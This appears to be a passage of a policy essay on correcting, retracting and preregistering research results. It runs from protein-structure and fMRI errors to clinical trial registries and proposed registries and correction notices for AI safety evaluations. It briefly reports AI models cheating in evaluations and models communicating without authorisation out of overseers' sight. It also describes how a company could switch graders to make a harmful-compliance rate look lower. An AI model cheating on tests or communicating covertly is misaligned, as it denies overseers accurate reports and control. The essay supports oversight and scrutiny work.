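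The usual quality statistics could not reveal the swap. In *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA*, Jeffrey (2009) deliberately reversed the sign in data from two other proteins. The statistics that researchers use to monitor this stage were almost the same for the correct and reversed data. In a sharp map, someone would probably have noticed that the protein's spirals turned the wrong way, but Chang's first map was too coarse to make this easy to see.

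The finished model fitted the data poorly, which was another warning sign. The researchers attributed this to disorder in the crystal and fitted 16 copies of the model at once. This improved the main fit statistic, but mostly by giving a wrong model more freedom to match the data. Jeffrey thinks the researchers focused on getting that statistic into a publishable range and paid too little attention to how well the model matched the map.

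In September 2006, Roger Dawson and Kaspar Locher published a sharper structure of a related protein that was incompatible with Chang's. That December, *Retraction* (Chang, Roth and colleagues, 2006) withdrew three papers from *Science*, and two more retractions followed in other journals. *Retractions unsettle structural bio* (Gawrylewski) reports that other publications had cited the five papers 729 times. Corrected structures appeared in 2007.

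Five papers published between 2001 and 2005 had seemed to support one another, but they shared the faulty program, and the earlier structures influenced how the researchers read the later maps. Some biochemists had doubted the first structure from the start. Christopher Higgins of Imperial College told Gawrylewski that his group knew it was wrong but couldn't prove why. The retractions came too late for some grant applicants. *A Sign, a Flipped Structure, and a Scientific Flameout of Epic Proportions* (2007) quotes David Clarke, a biochemist who had served on grant panels, as recalling that applicants whose results conflicted with Chang's were "given a rough time".

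### False positives in brain imaging

Functional MRI (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen to find which parts of the brain are active. Analysis software divides the brain into small cubes called voxels and tests each for activity. With so many tests, some voxels will look active by chance.

One common remedy is to look for clusters. The software marks every voxel that passes a preliminary threshold, then tests whether any group of neighbouring marked voxels is larger than chance would produce. The standard methods calculate how large a chance cluster can be by assuming that the similarity between voxels fades quickly with distance and that the images are equally smooth across the brain.

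In *Cluster failure* (2016), Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson tested these methods on scans of healthy people at rest. They analysed the scans as if the people had been doing a task, or compared random groups of them, so almost any effect had to be a false alarm. They ran 3 million of these group analyses across the three main software packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI, and an alternative method that makes fewer assumptions.

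A correct method would find a false effect in 5% of analyses. With a lenient preliminary threshold of p = 0.01, the standard cluster methods could find one in 50% or more. With a stricter threshold of p = 0.001, the rate was much lower but still usually above 5%. The main reason was that distant voxels were more alike than the software assumed, so large clusters appeared by chance more often.

A false-alarm rate of 50% means that half of analyses would report at least one effect when none exists. Many real studies examine effects that do exist, so the rate doesn't mean that half of published findings are false. The most widely repeated figure, 70%, came from settings that few studies use. For a more common type of test, the rate was typically 10–20%, according to BrainFacts' *Are fMRI data analysis methods reliable*.

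The researchers then had to correct their own paper. They had written that their results called into question the validity of some 40,000 fMRI studies, which was roughly the entire literature. Nichols publicly regretted the number and made a rough estimate of how many papers had used the worst setting, explained in Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Errata for Cluster failure*:

40,000 × 0.80 × 0.59 × 0.79 × 0.24 ≈ 3,580

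The factors are the share of papers with original data, the share of those that corrected for multiple tests, the share of those that used clusters, and the share of those that used a threshold of 0.01 or more lenient. The last factor came from 115 of 480 papers. Sampling error in that factor alone could put the total between about 3,000 and 4,100. The calculation also implied that about 13,000 papers had made no correction for multiple tests, which Nichols considered a worse fault.

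PNAS initially refused to publish the erratum because it corrected an interpretation and not a fact. It later agreed, and the sentence about 40,000 studies now refers to "a number of fMRI studies". The refusal was a mistake, because the simulations were sound and the original sentence was what misled people.

In *Cluster failure revisited*, Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018) repeated the tests with more realistic imaginary tasks and again found too many false alarms. They also revised the estimate to about 2,500 of 23,000 papers, or 11%. The earlier estimate was a larger number of papers but a similar share, 9%.

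### Why the brain-imaging papers stayed in print

No mass retraction followed. Scientific American's *After Another Statistical Speed Bump* reported in August 2016 that someone would have to examine the affected papers one by one, and that this was unlikely.

In Chang's case, the fault invalidated every result the program produced. One research group had written all five papers, knew which program it had used, and could see that its structures were wrong. The brain-imaging fault only made false positives more likely, so a better analysis would probably still find the strong effects but might not find those that had barely passed the significance threshold.

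Researchers would have had to reanalyse the original data to find out which results still held, but most laboratories had not shared or archived the data. Many papers contained only pictures of the active regions or tables of their peaks. Nichols argued that complete statistical maps would have allowed at least an approximate check of each result. Like Failure-First's stored transcripts, such maps would have let researchers apply a new method to old material without repeating the experiment.

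It is also unclear whether the papers contained errors. ICMJE limits corrections to errors of fact that the authors should have recognised at the time, and excludes changes in accepted methods. A paper that used standard software in the standard way might not qualify. But Flandin and Friston (2017), in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, defended the software by arguing that the failure occurred only with lenient thresholds and was already well known. If it was, authors who used a lenient threshold had less excuse for not recognising the error.

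Journals would still have found it hard to justify a notice on every suspect paper, because a lenient threshold made a result less certain but didn't show it was wrong. A batch of expressions of concern might have helped readers, but journals couldn't have compiled a complete list because many authors hadn't reported their threshold.

Many researchers also kept using lenient thresholds after the warning. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* covered 388 studies, of which 270 used cluster methods. Among those, 121 used a threshold more lenient than 0.001 and 21 didn't report one. Together they made up 53% of the 270, down from about 61% in an earlier survey. Most FSL users had kept the program's default of 0.01, so changing the default would probably have reached more of them than another paper about the problem.

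### How a notice reaches readers

A retraction helps only if people who use the paper find out about it. Readers may have an old copy or know the paper only from someone else's reference list, so publishers also need to send the notice in a form that computers can read.

Most journal articles have a DOI, an identifier that keeps working if the article moves to another web address. Crossref, a nonprofit that registers DOIs, stores a record describing each article, and the publisher can add a retraction or correction to that record. Some publishers also display a Crossmark button, which shows readers the article's current status.

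Many publishers failed to register their retractions with Crossref. By September 2023, they had registered just under 14,000, according to Science Editor (2024). The database compiled by Retraction Watch, a news site that tracks retractions, contained 43,000, so publishers had registered at most about a third of the retractions listed there.

Crossref has since taken over the database, which had grown to more than 58,000 retractions as of Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2025). Crossref now supplies both the publishers' records and the database's through one open interface, so a library catalogue or reference manager can check a paper automatically.

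NISO, a US standards organisation for libraries and publishers, tried to make the notices consistent. Its voluntary guidelines, *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), recommend how to create, pass on and display this information. COPE now tells journals to follow NISO's practices and to keep retraction notices free to read.

A correct retraction notice can still fail to reach someone who is about to cite the paper. *Retracted articles* (2026), a forum post by one user of the reference manager Zotero, describes a paper that Zotero did not flag several months after its publisher had marked it as retracted at Crossref in December 2025. The user suspected that Zotero relied only on the Retraction Watch database, which had apparently not picked up the notice.

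### What happens to citations

Researchers continue to cite retracted papers, usually without mentioning the retraction. *Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2021) examined 7,813 retracted papers listed in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. Of the 13,252 passages it collected that cited one of these papers after its retraction, only 5.4% acknowledged the retraction. *NISO's Communication of Retractions, Removals and Expressions of Concern (CREC) Recommended Practice* (Bakker, 2025) gives about 5% as the general result of such studies.

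Not all the other passages were careless. Some authors will have finished their papers before the retraction, and others may have cited something the error didn't affect. But these reasons are unlikely to explain most of the 95%.

Telling authors directly that they have cited retracted work has had little effect. Avenell, Bolland and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 88 systematic reviews and clinical guidelines that had cited retracted clinical trials. About half would probably have different findings without the retracted trials. The researchers emailed the authors, and varied whether they also emailed co-authors or the journal's editor. A year later, only about one in ten carried a published notice. COPE's new guidelines could put more pressure on journals, because they give grounds for retracting reviews whose conclusions rely on retracted work.

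AI models can also pass on retracted results. Weikuan Gu of the University of Tennessee and colleagues asked ChatGPT questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. Its answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three, according to a news story republished by the AI Incident Database. The test used GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced, so current systems may do better. They can flag a retraction only if they look up the paper's status or if the warning was in their training data.

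### Preprints, conferences and OpenAI's withdrawn proofs

Machine-learning researchers usually publish first on arXiv, a public server for papers that no journal has yet reviewed. Authors can replace a paper at any time, and arXiv keeps every version with its date. If they withdraw it, arXiv adds a notice as the newest version and leaves the earlier ones available. This gives readers a better history than most company web pages do. But authors usually decide whether to revise or withdraw a paper, and they can replace a wrong number without explaining the change.

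Conferences are the field's main publishing venues, but their organisers change every year, so an author who finds an error three years later may have no editor to write to. But practice varies. The ACL Anthology, an archive of conference papers on language processing, publishes revisions and errata and marks retracted papers.

In 2025, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues proposed that machine-learning conferences create a "Refutations and Critiques" track. Researchers would submit papers that challenge earlier work, and reviewers would judge them like other research. The proposal's example was a critique of a paper that a major conference had selected for an oral presentation. A track would give researchers a reason to write critiques, which currently earn little credit. It wouldn't by itself change the status of the original paper, so a reader who found only that paper would get no warning.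 The conference would also need to link the two papers and decide when a refutation was strong enough to justify a retraction.

A company can withdraw a result quickly without an editor. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported, whereas Chang's sign error had gone uncorrected for five years.

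One likely reason for the difference is that a mathematician can check a proof from the page, whereas a reader of Chang's papers needed both the data and the program. About 45% of OpenAI's papers also came with proof code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics. A safety score is more like Chang's structures, because readers need the transcripts and the grader to check it.

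The three withdrawals amount to 0.4% of the manuscripts. This figure counts only what OpenAI withdrew within a day, so it isn't an error rate. The withdrawals did the company little harm, since 719 manuscripts remained. A company would find it harder to withdraw a safety claim that supported the release of its main product.

### What self-correction costs an author

Researchers may hide mistakes because they expect to lose their reputation, and retraction does harm authors on average. *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) compared earlier papers by authors who had a retraction with closely matched papers by others. Citations to each earlier paper fell by an average of 6.9% a year, but there was no such drop when the authors had reported the error themselves.

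Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2017), in *The Career Effects of Scandal*, found that citations to scientists' earlier work fell by about 10% after they had a paper retracted. Eminent scientists lost more than others after misconduct, but not after honest mistakes. These findings fit the idea that colleagues punish signs of dishonesty more than error, which is a reason to state the cause in the retraction notice.

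Neither study proves that reporting an error protects the person who reports it. Authors who come forward may already have had better reputations or made less serious mistakes. Citations also measure only one part of a reputation and don't show who failed to get a job or a grant. Researchers who found an error and kept quiet appear in the data only if someone else exposes them, so the studies can't compare reporting an error with successfully hiding it. The evidence is good enough to say that an honest correction need not ruin a scientist, but not to rule out lesser harm.

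Corrections may harm companies differently than they harm scientists. A scientist's colleagues can often recognise an honest mistake, while a customer or journalist may notice only that a safety figure was wrong. A company may also lose sales to a rival that has not yet corrected its own figures. Citation studies don't measure either effect.

### What does not carry over to lab reports

COPE wants the editor, not the publisher, to make the final decision on a retraction, partly to limit the influence of business interests. An AI company is the author, editor and publisher of its system card. METR knew of the problems with Anthropic's SHADE-Arena results but had no power to put a notice on the card. In science, a university investigates blame separately, but this case had no equivalent body.

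System cards often lack the permanent identifier that Crossref and reference managers need to attach a retraction to the right document. ICMJE asks journals to state prominently on old versions that a newer one is available. The original Opus 4.6 card has no such notice.

A journal normally retracts a whole paper, which would be a clumsy way to correct a system card with hundreds of results. If one cheating rate is wrong, readers still need the biological and cybersecurity test results in the same document. A DOI for the card would identify the document but not the incorrect rate.

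Most people who rely on a card also never cite it. Avenell and colleagues could find 88 reviews and guidelines because those documents had published reference lists. A hospital that chose a model partly because of its failure rate, or an official who used the rate in a briefing, may never publish anything that refers to the card. If the rate turns out to be wrong, the company has no list of people to tell.

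## What clinical trial registries record, and what they would add to AI evaluation

Retraction notices deal with faulty results after people have relied on them. Clinical trial registries address an earlier problem, which is that researchers can choose which result to present as the main one after seeing their data.

Suppose a drug does nothing, and its trial measures 12 independent outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks and blood pressure. With the usual statistical test, each outcome has a 2.5% chance of favouring the drug by luck, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975¹², or about 26%. The researchers could then write their paper around that outcome. Replacing the planned outcome with another without saying so is called outcome switching.

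### How a registry works

A registry is a public database in which researchers describe a trial before they enrol any patients. They name a primary outcome, which is the measurement they will use to judge whether the treatment worked, and state when they will take it. For example, they might choose blood pressure at 12 months. Without a fixed time, they could measure at three, six and 12 months and report only the best result. They can update the entry later, but the registry keeps every earlier version with its date.

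Registration was largely voluntary until medical journals made it a condition of publication. In 2004, the 11 member journals of the ICMJE announced that they would consider a trial only if its researchers had registered it by the time enrolment began. The rule applied to trials that started enrolling after 1 July 2005. *Update on Trials Registration* (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2005) listed 20 fields that researchers had to fill in, including the funder, the planned number of participants and the primary outcome.

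US law allows later registration but also requires sponsors to report results. Under eCFR's *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (2016), a trial's sponsor has until 21 days after the first patient enrols to register on the government's registry, ClinicalTrials.gov. The results are due within a year of the last measurement of the primary outcome, though a sponsor still seeking approval for the product can postpone them for up to two years. The sponsor must label each outcome as primary, secondary, otherwise planned in advance, or chosen afterwards.

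The law also gives a sponsor that discovers an error 15 days to correct the registration and 25 days to correct the results. This duty ends once the sponsor has submitted all the required results and dealt with any problems that the registry's staff raised. The deadlines would not apply if the sponsor found a statistical mistake like METR's two years after that.

### What registries revealed and failed to prevent

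Registration made outcome switching easier to detect but did not stop it. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015, comparing each paper with the plan the researchers made before the trial began. All five journals were listed as endorsing reporting guidelines that allow researchers to change an outcome if they disclose the change, so *COMPare* counted disclosed changes as correct.

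Even so, 58 of the 67 trials had discrepancies. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. On average, each paper also included 5.4 new outcomes without identifying them as new.

The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* rejected all 20 letters it received, and *JAMA* rejected all 11. *The Lancet* published 16 of 20, after an average of 150 days.

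Some of the editors' replies were weak. The *New England Journal* argued that interested readers could compare the paper with the registry themselves, but this had taken the COMPare team between one and seven hours per trial. Both that journal and *JAMA* also said they lacked the space to report every planned outcome, although papers regularly included unplanned ones. The editors of *Annals of Internal Medicine* made a better point, that a planned outcome can turn out to be a poor one. But COMPare did not object to changing such an outcome if the paper disclosed the change.

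COMPare did not judge whether the discrepancies affected a trial's conclusions, so the 58 papers were not necessarily misleading. The team knew of only two mistakes among the 756 discrepancies it had reported, and it acknowledged both.

Comparing a paper with the latest registry entry can miss a change, because the researchers may have edited the entry to match the paper. *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* (Holst, Haslberger and colleagues, 2023) therefore examined the full registry histories of 1,746 trials at German university medical centres. In 142 of them, researchers had added, dropped, promoted or demoted a primary outcome after the trial started. Thirty-six trials had such a change after the results were published.

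For a random sample of 292 trials, the team also read the published papers. The primary outcome had changed at some point in 161 trials (55%), and only two of those papers disclosed the change. In 41 trials, the paper matched the latest registry entry, and the change was visible only in the registry's history. Many changes were small, such as a more precise description of the same measurement, but 67 of the 292 trials had a major one. The reviewers often disagreed at first about whether a paper matched its registry entry, partly because some papers did not clearly identify a primary outcome.

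Many sponsors also never post their results. The US drug regulator found no results on ClinicalTrials.gov for 29.6% of the trials that very likely had to report them (FDA, 2026). In March it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. It can fine violators up to $10,000 a day, according to RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*. But McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* reports that the FDA has sent 232 preliminary notices and eight formal ones since 2013 and has issued no fines. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, reports two more letters in October.

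Commercial sponsors sometimes report trial results more often than public ones do. Of French trials completed in 2021, 69% of private-sector trials had results in a registry within three years, compared with 21% of public-sector trials, according to Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026).

### Did registration change the results?

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, funded by the same US institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had been registered before publication.

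Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than their main outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose the main outcome at the end, almost half of the later trials could have looked successful.

This drop fits the idea that registration stopped researchers from picking favourable outcomes, but the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the drop.

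Another reason for doubt is that 18 of the 25 later trials in their tables had started before 2000, some as early as 1991, so many had probably enrolled patients before they registered. Null results are also common in very large trials. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, only 33 of 120 significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. There is therefore much stronger evidence that registries expose outcome switching than that they prevent it.

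### An entry for one safety test

AI testers can switch graders more easily than medical researchers can switch outcomes, because they can re-grade stored transcripts in minutes. In Zhang's study, 12 versions of a judge's prompt produced very different harmful-response rates from the same answers. A company that tried all 12 and published only the lowest rate would mislead readers, even though it had really measured that rate.

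The company in the invented example could register the safety test for its next model like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Registered | 1 September 2026, a week before the first run |
| Model | Release candidate for ExampleChat 2, exact snapshot to be added before the first run |
| Safeguards | Product system prompt on, filters on live traffic off |
| Primary outcome | Share of 400 harmful requests with which the model complies, one try each |
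| Items | Refusal set 3.0.0, hash c81d… |
| Elicitation effort | Two testers spend 40 hours each looking for the best attack prompt on 100 practice requests, then use it on all 400 |
| Grader | examplejudge-2026-08-10, judge prompt 4, hash 5e2a… |
| Exclusions | None. A request with no reply after three attempts counts as compliance |
| Threshold | Upper end of the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval below 10% |
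| Decision | If the result misses the threshold, no release until a new snapshot passes a newly registered test |
| Secondary outcomes | Compliance rate in each policy area |
| Results due | Day of release, or 60 days after the first run if there is no release |

Many of these fields also belong in the provenance record, which describes what the company did, but the registry entry commits the company to a plan. Elicitation effort is how hard the testers try to draw out the behaviour they are looking for. If the company could stop whenever the score looked safe, a low rate might only mean that the testers had not tried very hard. The exclusion rule matters because, in the company's earlier test, two excluded requests could have decided whether the model met the release rule.

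An entry also reveals missing results. If the company registers five tests and publishes four, readers know to ask about the fifth.

### How a changed grader would appear

Suppose the company changes the judge's prompt twice. The entry's public history would look like this:

| Date | Event | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Company registers judge prompt 4 | |
| 5 September | Prompt 5 replaces prompt 4 | Prompt 4 counted long refusals as compliance in 9 of 100 practice answers |
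| 8 September | First run. Prompt 5 flags 36 of 400 answers | |
| 12 September | Prompt 6 replaces prompt 5 and flags 24 of 400 answers | "Improved accuracy" |

The company made the first change before it had a result, and gave evidence that anyone with the practice answers could check. It made the second change after the model had failed. The upper end of the interval is about 12% with 36 flagged answers and about 8.8% with 24, which is low enough for the model to pass.

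Prompt 6 may still be the better grader. Failure-First also changed graders after publishing its results, and was right to. Readers can use the dates to see which changes need closer checking. For the change of 12 September, the company should publish both results and keep the one from prompt 5 as the primary outcome. People who don't know which prompt flagged which answer could then read the transcripts that the two prompts graded differently. If these readers mostly agree with prompt 6's grades, the company has good evidence that the change was an improvement.

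Histories from many tests would also show whether late grader changes tend to lower failure rates, which a single test's history can't show. If these changes were equally likely to raise or lower a failure rate, the chance of eight in a row all lowering it would be 1 in 256.

Dates in an AI evaluation registry are harder to trust than those in a medical one, however. Enrolling a patient involves hospitals and ethics committees, so other people know when a trial began. A company can test a model privately, look at the result and then register the test as if it had not yet been run. An outside auditor could compare the entry's date with the company's logs, but would have to trust that the logs were complete.

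### Preregistered studies of AI judges

Some AI researchers already preregister their plans. Zhang and Yang logged 17 amendments to theirs, each before they had seen the results it affected. Readers can check what they changed.

Sunkavalli reported predictions that failed as well as those that succeeded. One failed prediction was that new versions of a judge would become harsher or more lenient while their agreement with human scores stayed the same, which would make the shift hard to notice. In four of the five upgrades, the agreement changed too. After losing access to Claude Sonnet 4, Sunkavalli did not replace it, because the original plan had ruled out substitutes for any judge in an upgrade comparison. Sunkavalli also tested possible remedies, such as calibration, and labeled these tests as additions made after the original plan.

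These studies suggest that preregistration is practical for AI evaluation. But neither research team had a product waiting for release, so the studies can't show whether a company would keep to its plan when a result threatened a launch. The shared database that Batzner and colleagues built collects results after the tests are over, so a reader can't use it to find tests that a company planned but never reported.

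### Objections

Attackers could learn from a public entry what a company tests for, and competitors could learn when it plans to release a model. US law deals with a similar problem for medical devices. The sponsor of a trial of an unapproved device must register the trial on time, but the regulations in the eCFR delay publication of the entry until the regulator has approved the device, unless the sponsor agrees to earlier publication. An AI company could likewise give the full entry to a custodian and publish only the entry's date and hash.

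Sealed entries create two risks. As with hashed test items, a company could seal several versions and open the one that suited it, so the registry would have to publish how many entries each company had sealed. Under the device rule, an entry can also stay hidden if the device is never approved, so an AI registry should open its entries by a fixed date even if the model is never released. Some details, such as questions about biological weapons, may have to remain sealed, and an outside body would then have to confirm that the company had followed its plan.

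Companies may also object that registration would slow down releases. Filling in the entry should take little time, since a company has to choose its items, grader and attack prompts before running a test anyway. Agreeing on the threshold could take longer, but the company needs one before it can base a decision on the result. The medical deadlines would be too long for AI. A company can finish a safety test within the 21 days that US law allows for registering a trial, and may replace the model within the year allowed for reporting results. An AI registry would need entries before the first run and results by the day of release.

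A more serious difficulty is that expert testers choose each question based on the model's last answer, and a fixed script would miss much of what they find. Medical registration rules allow for exploration. The journal editors exempted phase 1 trials, whose main purpose is to look for major unknown side effects or to study how the body processes a drug, and US law also exempts phase 1 drug trials. AI companies could likewise explore freely and register only the tests they intend to cite as grounds for releasing a model. If testers need to adapt during one of those tests, the company can register the time limit and stopping rule in advance.

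Evidence of danger should count even if it comes from an unregistered probe, such as one showing that a model can help someone make a weapon. A reassuring result from an unregistered probe deserves less weight, because the company may have run several probes and reported only the best result.

Finally, a company could write entries too vague to bind it. De Angelis and colleagues complained in 2005 that some drug companies had entered "investigational drug" where the drug's name belonged. An AI company might similarly write "a state-of-the-art judge" or "an acceptable rate". A registry could automatically reject entries that lack a version identifier, a hash or a numerical threshold. It could also ask two outsiders to decide, using the entry and a set of practice transcripts, whether the model had passed. If they disagreed, the company would have to rewrite the entry.

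The threshold would probably be the hardest field to get companies to fill in, since none of the three company reports that Reed and colleagues examined gave a concrete one. Medical editors could refuse to publish a trial with an inadequate entry, but AI companies publish their own system cards, so a government or a large customer would have to make a complete entry a condition of approval or purchase.

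## When to correct, when to retract, and who decides

Registries and provenance records make it easier to notice that a safety figure was wrong or has changed. The company still has to decide what to tell its readers, and it will decide more fairly if it sets the rules before a problem arises.

### A decision procedure

The company should first check whether the figure was wrong under the method it had stated. If it said it counted any usable help as compliance, but its grader missed some, the figure was wrong. If the company has instead adopted a stricter definition of compliance since then, the figure was right under the old one.

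It should then compare the change with the uncertainty it published, which helps to decide how prominent a notice should be. A change that falls within that uncertainty can still come from an error. A 95% interval mostly reflects chance in which requests were selected for the test. If a grader misread ten transcripts, those ten verdicts are wrong however wide the interval is.

The consequences of a correction matter more than its size. A corrected figure might reverse the ranking of two models, cross a threshold or weaken a conclusion about risk. A change from 4.9% to 5.1% is well within the uncertainty of most tests, but it needs a prominent notice if a company's release rule sets a limit of 5%.

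Finally, the company has to check whether it can still re-grade the transcripts or re-run the snapshot. If it can do neither, it may be able to work out how large the error could be.

| What the company has found | What it should publish |
|---|---|
| The figure was wrong, but the right value lies within the published uncertainty and affects no comparison, threshold or conclusion | A changelog line with both values |
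| The figure was wrong, and the right value lies outside the published uncertainty or affects a comparison, threshold or conclusion | A correction with a full notice |
| The figure may be wrong, and the evidence still exists | An expression of concern until the company has examined the evidence |
| The figure is probably wrong, and nobody can work out the right value or a useful limit on the error | A retraction of the figure |
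| The figure was right by its stated method, but a newer instrument gives another value | A note that the new figure supersedes the old one |
| A conclusion no longer has enough support | A retraction of the conclusion, as well as any notice about the figure |

### A 4% rate that becomes 7%

Suppose a company may release a model only if the model complies with fewer than 5% of harmful requests. In a test of 1,000 requests, the judge flags 40 answers as compliant. The company publishes a rate of 4%, with an interval of 2.9% to 5.4%, and releases the model. Months later, an engineer notices that the software sent the judge only the first 2,000 tokens of each answer. Some answers began with a warning and gave the harmful instructions further down.

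The company has the transcripts but doesn't yet know the correct rate, so it publishes an expression of concern. It then reruns the judge on the full answers. The judge flags the same 40 answers and 30 more. Human reviewers confirm that the 30 new answers contain usable help, so the correct rate is 7%.

The company's method counted harmful help anywhere in an answer, so 4% was wrong. The new rate of 7% is outside the old interval and above the limit. The company should correct the figure and retract its statement that the model met the release rule. It then has to decide whether to withdraw the model, add a filter and test again, or keep the model available and explain why it accepts the higher rate.

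The release rule was also weak. The original interval reached 5.4%, so the test had not ruled out a true rate above 5%. A rule that required the interval's upper end to be below 5% would have stopped the release.

The remedy would be different if the software had worked properly and the 30 extra answers came from a stricter definition of compliance, for example one that includes general background on a dangerous topic. The 4% figure would still be correct under the old definition, and the 7% figure would supersede it. The company couldn't compare 7% directly with the 5% limit, because it chose that limit for the old definition. But if it changed the definition because the old one missed dangerous answers, the old figure would no longer support a claim of safety, and the company should retract that claim.

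In another variation, the company has deleted the transcripts and can't run the model again, but it has kept a log of how long each answer was. If only five of the unflagged answers were longer than 2,000 tokens, the cut-off hid at most five harmful answers, so the rate is at most 4.5%. The company could publish that range and keep its claim that the model met the rule. If 200 were that long, the rate could be as high as 24%, and the company should retract the figure.

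### What should reopen a claim

In the invented case, the company found its error because an engineer happened to notice it. A company can also decide in advance which events will make it re-audit an old claim. The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists several for companies that follow it, including a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one, a material change in the model's abilities, access to new tools, and a material improvement in evaluation methods. A company must also look again when a condition it named in advance is met.

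The cases in earlier sections suggest some more:

- Someone finds a fault in a grader, item set or program that appears in several provenance records.
- An outside tester gets a result well outside the published interval.
- Test items turn up in the model's training data.
- Another developer reports a failure that could have happened in the company's own tests. OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to search its cybersecurity transcripts.

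A fixed review date can prompt companies to recheck claims that no event has called into question. Under the EU code, companies update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, but they can skip the update if the model's abilities and behaviour haven't changed. That exception makes sense for tracking changes in a model, but it doesn't help find old mistakes, because a figure for an unchanged model may have been wrong from the start.

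A re-audit can begin with a small check. In the invented case, the judge had misgraded 30 of 1,000 answers, so a person reading a random sample of 100 would have had about a 96% chance of seeing at least one of them.

Companies should re-audit figures whether they make a model look safe or dangerous, to avoid the one-sided checking in Anthropic's staff survey.

### What a notice must contain

The invented company could publish this notice:

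| Part of the notice | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | REF-031: "complied with 4% of harmful requests" |
| Old value | 4.0%, or 40 of 1,000, with an interval of 2.9% to 5.4% |
| New value | 7.0%, or 70 of 1,000, with an interval of 5.5% to 8.8% |
| Cause | The judge received only the first 2,000 tokens of each answer |
| Figures checked | This model and one sibling, whose rate stays at 2% |
| Figures not checked | Three older models, because the company deleted their transcripts. It has retracted their figures |
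| Effect on conclusions | The company retracts its statement that the model met the 5% release rule. It has added a filter and will repeat the test by 6 November |
| Dates | Problem noticed on 5 October, expression of concern on 7 October, correction on 16 October |
| Old version | Link to the original system card, which now carries a warning |

Companies often leave out some of these parts. OpenAI's changelog entry on HealthBench gave neither the old values nor the new ones, and Anthropic left an outdated conclusion under the corrected cheating rates for Claude Opus 4.

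Readers need the list of unchecked figures to judge how much a reassurance covers, but it is easy to forget. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic which period, models and types of evaluation its search of 141,006 runs had covered, and whether the three incidents it had found were the only ones. A fourth incident had happened in runs that the search left out.

The date of discovery can also be unclear, since people may see signs of a problem before anyone recognises it. According to Casar's letter, OpenAI acknowledged that an internal team had observed its models' unauthorised communication in late May but nobody escalated it. OpenAI disclosed its incident in July. A notice should give both the date of the earliest known sign and the date the company understood what it meant.

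Testing laboratories already follow rules like these under ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for laboratories that test products and materials, such as drinking water or steel. The 2017 edition requires a laboratory that changes an issued report to identify the change clearly and, where appropriate, give the reason. The laboratory must make the change in a further document marked as an amendment. A complete replacement needs its own identifier and a reference to the original. An AI company that followed these rules could not replace the numbers in a launch post without publishing a notice of the change.

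The standard also covers work that did not meet the laboratory's own procedures or the customer's requirements. The laboratory must judge how serious the fault is and analyse its effect on earlier results. If necessary, it must notify the customer and recall the work. The invented company would therefore have to look for other tests that used the same software, even if nobody had complained about them.

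The rule on notification protects the public less well, because the customer is usually whoever ordered the test. A firm that tests a model for an AI company could meet the standard by telling that company privately. For published figures, the duty would have to extend to readers. A company can't identify everyone who has read a system card, but it knows its business customers and could write to them about a wrong safety figure, as companies commonly do about a price change.

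### What the law requires

Laws on advanced AI contain several duties to update a document as the model or the risks change, but very few duties to correct the record by telling readers that an earlier statement was wrong.

The EU code combines the two for serious errors. It applies to general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm, and a company that follows it gives the EU's AI Office a report justifying why it considers the model's risks acceptable. Under Measure 7.6, the company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification "has been materially undermined". One example is a development that suggests the risk assessment was materially inaccurate, which would include a serious grading error. The updated report needs a version number, a date and a changelog explaining how and why it changed.

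If the invented company had used its 4% figure to justify the risks of such a model, it would have to update its report. An error that made the model look more dangerous than it was would not require an update, because the justification would still hold. The code sets no firm deadline for finishing the update, only a "reasonable amount of time". Once the company confirms the update, it has five business days to give the AI Office access. The public may see nothing, since companies have to publish a summary only when it is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

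Measure 10.1 of the code requires companies to keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations and results for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. But it doesn't mention transcripts, so a company might keep a full description of a test and still be unable to re-grade it.

Following the code is optional. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It also says that enforcement of the underlying rules was due to start in August 2026.

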